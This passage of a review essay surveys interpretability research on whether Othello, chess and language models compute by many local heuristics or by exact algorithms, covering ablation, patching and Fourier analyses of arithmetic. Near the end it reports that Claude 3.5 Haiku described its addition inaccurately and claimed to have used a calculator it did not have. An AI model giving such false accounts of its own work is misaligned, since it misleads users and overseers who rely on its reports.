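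In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%. Both figures may be too low. A count of every possible line shows that the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for moves to the four central squares, which are never empty. If the group counted these as missed, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur in a game.

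The pattern neurons are good evidence that many local rules contribute to the network's output, but not that those rules are unreliable, since a detector with an F1 score above 0.99 is hardly ever wrong about what it detects. The researchers selected these neurons for their accuracy, so the neurons may not be typical. But they are a large part of the mechanism for choosing moves, and that part looks more like a list of exact conditions than a collection of rough guesses.

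Cruder rules also seem to contribute. Some neurons, which the group called clock neurons, fire at certain stages of the game almost regardless of the moves played. The network could use them to favour corners and edges late in the game, since random games rarely reach those squares early, but how it uses them is unknown. In the logit lens, illegal moves next to occupied squares also tend to have higher logits than other illegal moves. A legal move must have an occupied neighbour, but many squares with one are still illegal.

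When the group ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, one at a time, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while every other square gained about 0.03%. These figures must be percentage points, because the gains of the 59 other squares roughly add up to the loss. In layer 7, by contrast, ablating a pattern neuron raised the move's probability by 15% on average, so these neurons had been suppressing moves that their own patterns made legal.

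Evening out the probabilities explains the suppression better than correcting mistakes does. Suppose each pattern adds 3 to a move's logit, and a position has two legal moves, one made legal by a single line and the other by two. Their logits are 3 and 6, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 5% and 95%. Both should be 50%, because the training games were random. A neuron in the last layer that subtracts 3 when both lines are present would fix this. Since one line is enough to make a move legal, the neuron would be removing a double count rather than an error.

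The 2024 group also suspected that the training objective was responsible. Its ablations can't confirm this, because removing any neuron that lowers a logit raises that logit. A better test would check whether the suppression is stronger for moves whose logits earlier layers have raised too far, and whether ablating many of these neurons at once makes the probabilities of legal moves less equal without making illegal moves more likely.

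### How far rules describe the neurons

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules with decision trees. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict its activation using a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of the board, the latest move and which discs had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

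That proportion depends on the cutoff and on the limit of four questions. Recognising a line of three opposing discs takes five conditions (an empty square, three opposing discs and a friendly one), so a tree limited to four questions could not fully describe a neuron that followed this rule exactly. A neuron that passes the cutoff may also vary in ways its tree doesn't capture.

To check that the trees captured what mattered, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they used the neurons' average activations instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

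They then tested specific rules. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two short lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and set to zero all the neurons whose trees responded to one of the lines. The move's probability should then fall when that line makes it legal, and fall much less when the other line does. For the 48 squares away from the centre, it fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points when the targeted line made the move legal and 3.1 points when the comparison line did. The difference was larger for drastic falls. The move lost more than 99% of its original probability in 7.7% of the target cases and 0.8% of the comparison cases, and it lost more than 90% in 34% of the target cases and 8% of the comparison cases.

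Removing a few rules thus does damage mainly where those rules apply, as expected if the network is a bag of heuristics. But in about two-thirds of the target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts moves using mechanisms they have not found. Results were weaker for squares near the centre, perhaps because those squares share more neurons.

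The researchers left layer 7 out of the replacement experiment because it seems to do "final output cleaning" that simple rules explain poorly. This would fit the idea that layer 7 evens out probabilities, since how much it should suppress a move depends on both the board and how strongly the earlier layers have raised the move's probability.

The more important gap in the evidence is in the early layers. Rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, whereas layers 0 to 4 appear to build up the board in a more distributed way. Misfiring rules such as L1N421 are in the early layers, so the evidence for local rules is stronger for the accurate rules in later layers than for the rules that are supposed to be unreliable.

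### Copying colours from earlier moves

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) gives a different account of the early layers, in which a circuit copies the colours of squares from earlier positions in the list of moves. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so an earlier board is a good first guess at the current one. But the circuit would have to swap "mine" and "theirs" whenever it copies from the other player's turn. Nanda and colleagues had already found heads that attend only to one player's moves, which would make such a swap easier. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported similar heads.

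Maar also considered rules that describe a single flip, each requiring a certain number of discs in one direction followed by a disc of the player who has just moved. His evidence is partly against the idea that individual neurons follow such rules. Singh and colleagues describe his circuits as passing changes of ownership from one move to the next. They say these circuits are not rule-based and that their trees cannot detect them.

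If the network rebuilds much of the board by copying earlier colours, "bag of heuristics" is only half right as a description of its method. Taking the previous colours and flipping the discs that were just flanked is a short procedure, and a person would do the same. The network also encodes which discs have just changed colour. Nanda and colleagues could read this from the activations, and when they removed it for one square, the predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had not flipped. Unlike a person, the network has to apply the procedure to boards it has not finished computing.

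### Why provisional guesses may be hard to avoid

A transformer's design limits what the network can copy. At each position in the list of moves, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed at that position and previous ones. Suppose layer 5 finishes computing the board at every position. It can't use the finished board after move 29 to compute the board after move 30, because only later layers can read that finished board. Layer 5 has to use the incomplete version from layer 4.

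A person following a game updates the board once per move, which can take 60 steps in a row. If a transformer used one layer for each exact update, eight layers would cover only the first eight moves. For later moves, it would have to use boards that are probably but not certainly right.

One reply to the 2024 group's report made this argument and concluded that rules which are usually true may be a sensible way to organise the computation. Its author couldn't think of a more systematic method that would fit into the network, but admitted to not having thought very hard. Another commenter, who had also tried to design the best possible method, thought the network's method might already be close to that.

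As the same reply points out, neurons in this network are tied to particular squares, so it matters little that L1N421's rule applies to only one part of the board. Even an exact rule would need counterparts elsewhere on the board. Such counterparts seem to exist for detecting occupied squares, but a close study of one neuron can't show whether they exist for flipping colours.

The argument explains why the network might need provisional guesses, but it doesn't prove that no better method exists. It fits the steady rise in the probe's accuracy from layer to layer, as well as Hazineh and colleagues' finding that even very shallow transformers encode the board to some extent. A single-layer network can't carry out a chain of updates, so whatever it encodes about colours must come from direct cues in the list of moves. The 2024 group raised a different possibility, that the network is too large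 for its task and can memorise many heuristics that a smaller one would have to replace with something more general.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network that receives the board directly doesn't have this problem. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can exchange information with every other. The researchers asked whether it picks moves only by recognising promising patterns or also computes what will happen next.

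The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. They numbered both players' moves in a single sequence, so the rook move is the third.

If the network computes this line, information about h4 should matter before the knight has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied the network's activations from the altered board into its run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability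 of 50% to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that the move is chosen divided by the probability that it isn't.) The most influential other square, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

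This is good evidence that a trained network can do more than recognise patterns in the current position, though it covers less than the word "look-ahead" might suggest. The researchers selected puzzles likely to need calculation, followed a single line of play in each, and don't claim to know what algorithm the network uses. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

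*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found signs of both, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. It also found that the network processes alternative lines of play, and that disrupting one often shifts its output to the other. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first square, other heads mattered when all three moves landed on the same square, and for some types no single head had a strong effect. The look-ahead may therefore consist of several mechanisms, each specialised for a certain kind of move sequence, which would make it less different from a bag of heuristics than it first appears.

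Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network can compute the right line and still play a different move. They used a version of the logit lens to read off the top move at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move was on top at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanisms worked much as usual in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Of the overridden solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. In 63% of the cases, the right move was still ahead after the last attention heads, so the neurons of the final layer must have displaced it.

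Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations in layer 13 to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 72% of the overridden solutions in puzzles they had not used to choose the setting. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 solutions and losing 129. They didn't trace how individual neurons implement the preference.

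The final layer usually improves the network's play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network reached a rating of 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier reached 1670. Puzzles are unusual positions in which a sacrifice is often the best move, so a heuristic that works in most games can fail there. In this network, a heuristic in the last layer can override a correct calculation, and these errors cluster in such positions.

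## Arithmetic in language models: tests by removing neurons

The Othello and chess networks each learned a single game, whereas a general language model learns arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, which makes a tidy procedure less likely. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the method four such models use: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", with no instructions or worked examples. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one pass through its layers, without first generating any intermediate steps.

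### From whole layers to single neurons

The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. They ran Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or one layer of neurons with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Then they measured whether this made 158 less probable and 38 more probable. They used 100 problems that the model normally solves for each of the four basic operations.

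The circuit starts with neurons in the first layer, which add information about each number at that number's position. For example, one neuron responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer. One head in layer 16 attends to the first number, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. Neurons in the second half of the model do most of the remaining computation. A probe at the equals sign can recover the answer with high accuracy only from layer 16 on.

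To check whether the circuit was complete, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average output. They then measured faithfulness by dividing the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, and rescaling this ratio so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96, but high faithfulness doesn't guarantee right answers. For example, suppose the ratio is 0.5 when every component is averaged, and the circuit alone gives the right answer a logit of 19.6 and a wrong answer the highest logit, 20. The circuit's ratio is then 0.98 and its faithfulness is 0.96, yet the model gets the problem wrong.

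The researchers narrowed the circuit further by patching individual neurons. In each of the later layers, the 200 most influential neurons, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high. This gives 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so the researchers analysed the four operations separately.

### Matching neurons to rules

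Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and saw many recognisable patterns. Some neurons are direct heuristics, which respond to a combination of both numbers and raise the logits of fitting answers, like the neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others are indirect heuristics, which respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when it is below 100. Their output often doesn't raise the logits of relevant answers and seems to supply information to later neurons instead.

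The researchers used these plots to draw up a list of rule types. A neuron might respond to a range of values, a remainder (such as results divisible by 8), a digit pattern (such as a 6 in the tens place), two equal numbers or, in division, a small set of unrelated results. An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule applied to 5,000 problems, the procedure took the 5,000 problems on which the neuron was most active (or, for direct heuristics, most promoted the correct answer) and checked how many of them the rule applied to. An overlap above 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

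The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even". For a rule that covers 3% of problems, an overlap of 60% is strong evidence. Each neuron also had many chances to match a rule, since the remainder rules alone cover 83 remainders, each of which could apply to either number or to the result.

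A match can also leave up to 40% of a neuron's strongest responses unexplained. The neuron may be misfiring on those problems, or it may be following a different rule exactly. The hypothesis depends on the first explanation, but the matching procedure doesn't distinguish between them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by what people can recognise. The 9% of neurons without a match showed no clear pattern, though they too might follow rules that nobody thought to include.

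### Removing one rule, or all the rules for one problem

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one rule should do the most damage where that rule applies. For each rule, the researchers picked 100 problems that satisfied it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had solved. For example, 226 − 68 satisfies the rule "the first number is even". They then set all the neurons matched to the rule to zero. On the problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

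One would expect a partial, targeted loss if the model adds up many rules. The researchers say the loss wasn't greater because the neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, and because other rules also support each problem. But the 29 points are only a rough measure of a single rule's importance. One neuron can match several rules, so removing one rule's neurons also removes parts of other rules, which makes the first rule seem more important than it is. Self-repair would make it seem less important.

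In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem that a model had solved. They listed the rules that the problem's numbers and answer satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy dropped much further than when they removed the same number of neurons matched to rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

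The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular answer depends on. But the comparison is less demanding than it seems, because a neuron whose rule doesn't apply to a problem is probably almost inactive on it, so setting it to zero changes very little. Removing neurons that are equally active on the problem but have the wrong labels would be a harder test. The experiment also doesn't show how the neurons come to fire on the right problems. If an exact procedure computed 158 and then used many specialised neurons to output it, removing those neurons would be just as damaging.

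Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rules to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed, and removing matched neurons was always far more harmful than removing random ones. The researchers found no sign of an earlier, competing method. But even at the end of training, Pythia does arithmetic poorly, with 30% accuracy in addition and 4% in subtraction. Its 75% accuracy in division overstates its ability, since the answer to half of the division problems is 0. Its training history may therefore not be typical of a model that has learned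 arithmetic well.

### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B solves 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. A bag of heuristics could produce the errors in two ways. Too few rules might apply to a problem, as the hypothesis predicts for rare inputs. Or enough rules might apply but support the right answer too weakly, because some neurons fail to fire when they should or give that answer a low logit.

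To find out, Nikankin and colleagues randomly sampled 50 problems the model had solved and 50 it had got wrong. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. They then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit. This total was slightly higher for the solved problems, so they concluded that weak support was the main cause of the errors.

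A sample of this size can't establish that. With 50 problems in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so the averages would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. The researchers call the advantage slight. The number of rules is somewhat more informative. The wrong answers had more matching neurons, so a large shortage of rules is unlikely to be the usual cause of errors, although a small one is possible.

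The two groups may also contain different mixes of operations. Llama3-8B makes mistakes more often in multiplication and division, so these operations will make up a larger share of a random sample of errors than of a random sample of solved problems. Comparing right and wrong answers within each operation would remove this difference.

The test also measured only the support for the right answer. A model could get a problem wrong even when many matching neurons strongly support the right answer, because the same neurons could support a wrong answer more. For each error, one would need to compare the heuristics' support for the right answer with their support for the answer the model gave.

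### Addition with waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic in terms of waves. The researchers trained GPT-2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right, then measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, many contributions rose and fell at regular intervals along the number line. In one layer, for example, the neurons raised the logits of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108.

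Any such pattern is a sum of waves, which Fourier analysis can separate. A wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118, so it favours numbers that end in 8. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 favours numbers near 108, but it falls by less than 0.01% one step from its peak, so it barely distinguishes 108 from 107. The wave with a period of 10 falls by 19% in one step. Waves with long periods therefore narrow the answer to a range, and waves with short periods distinguish between the numbers in that range.

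Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention heads, the neurons or both. The filters left the following accuracy:

| Where the filter acted | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors changed as predicted. When slow waves were removed from the neurons' output, the model usually kept the right last digit but missed by 10, 50 or 100. It missed by less than 6 when fast waves were removed from the attention heads' output. The two kinds of wave thus combine by AND, so the model needs both to get the answer right. This explains why removing one kind everywhere did so much more damage than removing a single rule in Llama3-8B, where other rules about size or last digits could partly make up for the loss.

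Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

As *a* increases, the point goes round each circle while also moving along a line, so it traces a kind of helix. Adding *b* turns the point further round each circle, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. In many layers, patching in an idealised helix worked nearly as well as patching in the model's real activations. The researchers suspect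 that the neurons use identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but couldn't isolate this step.

The circles may protect against imprecision. GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 lie very close to a straight line, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. Combining several imprecise signals may make the answer more accurate, as combining votes does in a jury.

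The account also explains some errors. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion into logits. The final logits contain a strong wave with period 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly, and a general bias towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more likely to be chosen. A failure to carry doesn't explain the answers that were 10 too low, because they didn't come mostly from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Zhou and colleagues found similar errors in models whose internals they couldn't inspect. All the wrong sums from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their tests were off by a multiple of 10. This pattern suggests that these models combine separate information about size and last digits, but it doesn't show how they compute either.

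### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features, patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, influence each other while the model computes 36 + 59. One path works with approximate sizes and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

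When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no such procedure in the features that produced the answer. The model had evidently learned to explain addition as people do separately from learning to add.

The feature for 6 and 9 is more general than a memorised answer. It is also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because volumes are numbered from the journal's founding and the year is therefore 1959 plus 36. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Each entry in this small addition table gives the last digit exactly but nothing else about the sum. The entries are therefore incomplete rather than unreliable, and by the stricter definition they aren't evidence for a bag of heuristics.

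Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found could also be described as waves. For example, a neuron that makes every answer ending in 8 more likely follows a rule about last digits, but its output is also a wave with a period of 10. The two accounts differ over whether a short formula generates the rules. If it does, there should be equally good neurons for the other nine last digits. Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of a larger collection of rules. In line with this view, the evidence for the helix is weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the Llama model probably uses a modified method.

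### A shared addition module

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a closer study of Llama3.1-8B, has since found a compact mechanism there too. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 into February, rather than counting round a circle of 12 months. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers patched the relevant activations from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

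The mechanism relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. They fall into groups, each of which handles one circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, illustrates this with 6 + 8. One group works out that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4. These facts are also true of 4 and 24, so the model also needs information about size. As in the networks trained on modular addition, one formula covers all the groups, so "algorithm" describes the mechanism better than "bag of heuristics".

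When the model gets a month question wrong, the error often comes after the addition. For "twenty months after October", it should compute 30 and convert that to June. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered incorrectly and patched the activations into addition problems. The correct sum came out in 63% of cases, which shows that the model had added correctly in those cases but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers by moving the sum to a different position on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully determine the answer.

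### Symbols, stories and code

Llama-3-8B solves 75.4% of a set of multiplications when they are written in symbols, 96.9% when they are written as Python code and 65.3% when they are written as word problems. To test whether the model uses different neurons for each format, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ranked the neurons separately for each format in this model and two smaller ones. They found that the formats share a core set of neurons, with the greatest overlap among the top 50 to 100 per layer. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

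Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures arise mostly because the same circuit is in the wrong state. However, by these layers the activations at the last position already contain the answer, so the copying may just have inserted the answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that the same neurons can output an answer in any format, but not why they failed to do so.

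The rules were less stable across formats than the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance. Still, if a neuron matches one rule in symbols and a somewhat different one in code, at least some of the rule labels must be approximations.

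The labels also suggest how a bag of heuristics and an addition module could coexist in one model. For additions written in symbols, about 79% of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to shared neurons concern the result rather than the two numbers being added. A neuron can respond to results that end in 8 only if the neuron itself or an earlier part of the model has worked out the last digit. In GPT-J, the layers that build the sum come before those that turn it into logits. In Llama3.1-8B, the 28 neurons are in layer 18, near the start of the range in which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics. Many of the later neurons may therefore convert a finished sum into an answer. Ablating the 28 neurons and checking whether the later ones still respond to the right results would test this.

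### A bag with two main cues

Comparing quantities with units seems to involve far fewer rules. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that they relied on which number was larger and which unit was larger. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

When two lengths were nearly equal, the two cues explained much more of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences than the true ratio did. The gap was smaller over the whole range of metric lengths, where the cues explained 82% and the true ratio alone explained 69%. Exact and crude comparisons usually agree on easy questions, so most of the evidence for heuristics has to come from hard ones.

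These cues are also a different kind of heuristic from the rules in Llama3-8B. Sasaki and colleagues derived the cues from the structure of the task, then checked whether they predict and steer the model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues started from the responses of single neurons. Many neurons could together produce one cue. The comparison study provides stronger evidence about errors, while the arithmetic study is more specific about where the rules are in the model.

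### Whether better arithmetic needs a different model

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that making language models better at mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because adjusting a finished model would leave it dependent on heuristics. They also warned that their findings might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating the digits.

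The transformer architecture doesn't prevent exact addition. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer, trained only to add, that handles the digits in separate parallel streams. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add numbers of several digits and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, without finding any way for it to fail. How a model represents numbers can also greatly affect how accurately it adds. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add from scratch, it reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when they gave it number representations already learned from ordinary text.

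Modest retraining can also correct many errors in a general model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, returned to the month questions with intervals of up to 95 months. Llama3.1-8B answered 36.3% of them correctly. The researchers trained a small set of additional parameters on questions where the month's number and the interval add up to at most 24, and accuracy on the full set rose to 71.9%. In a second version, they trained the model only to place the month and the interval more precisely on its internal circles, not to give the right answer, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

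However, the more precise circles accounted for only part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied them from the retrained model into the original, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something else that mattered. Accuracy improved most for sums up to 36, not far beyond the range used in training, so the training didn't produce a fully general method.

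The evidence so far doesn't suggest that language models need a new architecture, at least for simple arithmetic. Researchers have improved their arithmetic by steering them, without retraining. A larger model of the same design can also do better, though not at every operation. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-70B solved 99% of multiplications and 73% of divisions, while Llama3-8B solved 84% and 92%.

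### One step or many

In all these experiments, the model answers at once, without writing out its working. Language models have become far better at mathematics since 2024, in large part because developers have trained them to reason in written steps. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next step instead of finishing the whole calculation within a fixed number of layers. To subtract 68 from 226, it can first write that 226 − 60 is 166 and then subtract 8.

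Models could still use heuristics within each step. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chain is right only 61% of the time, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes. Reliable rules for easy steps may therefore matter more than mediocre rules for hard problems. The methods used to study one-step arithmetic are hard to apply to these chains because relevant information may be spread over many generated tokens. Sasaki and colleagues give this as a reason for not studying models that reason at length.

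Written steps also don't always show how a model got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the answer from the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and appears to have guessed.

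## Layers and heads that oppose earlier ones in ordinary use

Most of the arithmetic experiments looked for neurons that support the right answer. If unreliable rules also correct each other, some parts of a model should counteract what earlier parts have written, even when the model runs normally. In the Othello network, neurons in the last layer lower the scores of legal moves, but probably only to even out the probabilities. Language models contain far more of this opposition, and it is hard to tell how much of it is related to mistakes.

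### How much pulls against an answer

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how strongly each neuron and each attention-head channel (64 per head in his main model) pushes for or against the token a model is about to predict. He calculated this as the amount each one adds to that token's logit, relative to the average token in the vocabulary. He studied 18 language models. He trained six himself, and the other 12 were published models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters.

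The negative contributions came to a median of seven times the net total. For every 8 points in favour of the predicted token, there were 7 against it, leaving a net of 1. In Oskin's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, there were 20 points against for every 21 in favour.

A sum of unreliable rules should look much like this. In the earlier illustration, each rule's contribution had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the negative contributions would average 3.5 times the net total. If the mean is about 0.05, the ratio rises to seven, and each rule pushes the wrong way 48% of the time. But any large set of contributions that nearly cancel, for whatever reason, will produce a high ratio, so the ratio alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

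Oskin tested whether the opposition serves to reject wrong answers. If it did, a token that came close to winning should meet more of it than other tokens do. He collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, a hundred pairs for each of six models. At the end of one passage, he examined the token that wins in the other. In GPT-2, the negative contributions to this losing token were 86% as large as the positive ones, compared with 88% for another of the model's fifty most likely tokens. The two figures were just as close in the other five models. The losing token usually lost because the winner had more support. When Oskin removed the eight components that most lowered the losing token's score, it became the prediction in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and he reports that the same removal would help any token as much.

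Oskin therefore attributes most of the opposition to upkeep, the work of moving information between layers and keeping many concepts apart in one vector. He found that a fixed linear map accounts for 74% of what a layer in his main model adds to the residual stream. His formula takes a square root, so the map explains about 55% of the variance. When he replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still chose the same token 92% of the time. The components' average activations, which don't depend on the input, produced about three quarters of the opposition in his main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in two newer models, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

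These results are evidence against special circuits for rejecting particular words, but opposition could still be spread out and useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes a few unusually large dimensions of the residual stream that favour frequent words in almost any context. Other dimensions counterbalance them where a frequent word would be out of place. Opposition may also involve groups of more than eight components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies 20 "readers" and 24 "brakes" that push a model's answer in opposite directions. It tests them by removing whole groups at once.

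### Neighbouring layers

Totals at the output can't show whether later parts of a model respond to earlier ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the layers directly. They defined a layer's contribution $c_i$ as everything its attention heads and neurons add to the residual stream at one token, so $x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i$. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers:

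$$\cos(c_i, c_{i+1}) = \frac{c_i \cdot c_{i+1}}{\|c_i\|\,\|c_{i+1}\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two layers' contributions point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Layers that only add to each other's contributions should score zero or more. Across about 100,000 tokens of text, however, neighbouring layers averaged around −0.2. Most pairs averaged between −0.15 and −0.3, and the lowest average was about −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or somewhat aligned.

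The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, may explain the exceptions. With only two such families, other differences could be responsible.

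A similarity of −0.2 is only a partial reversal. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. This cancellation accounts for only 4% of the second contribution's squared length, so most of what a layer writes does something else.

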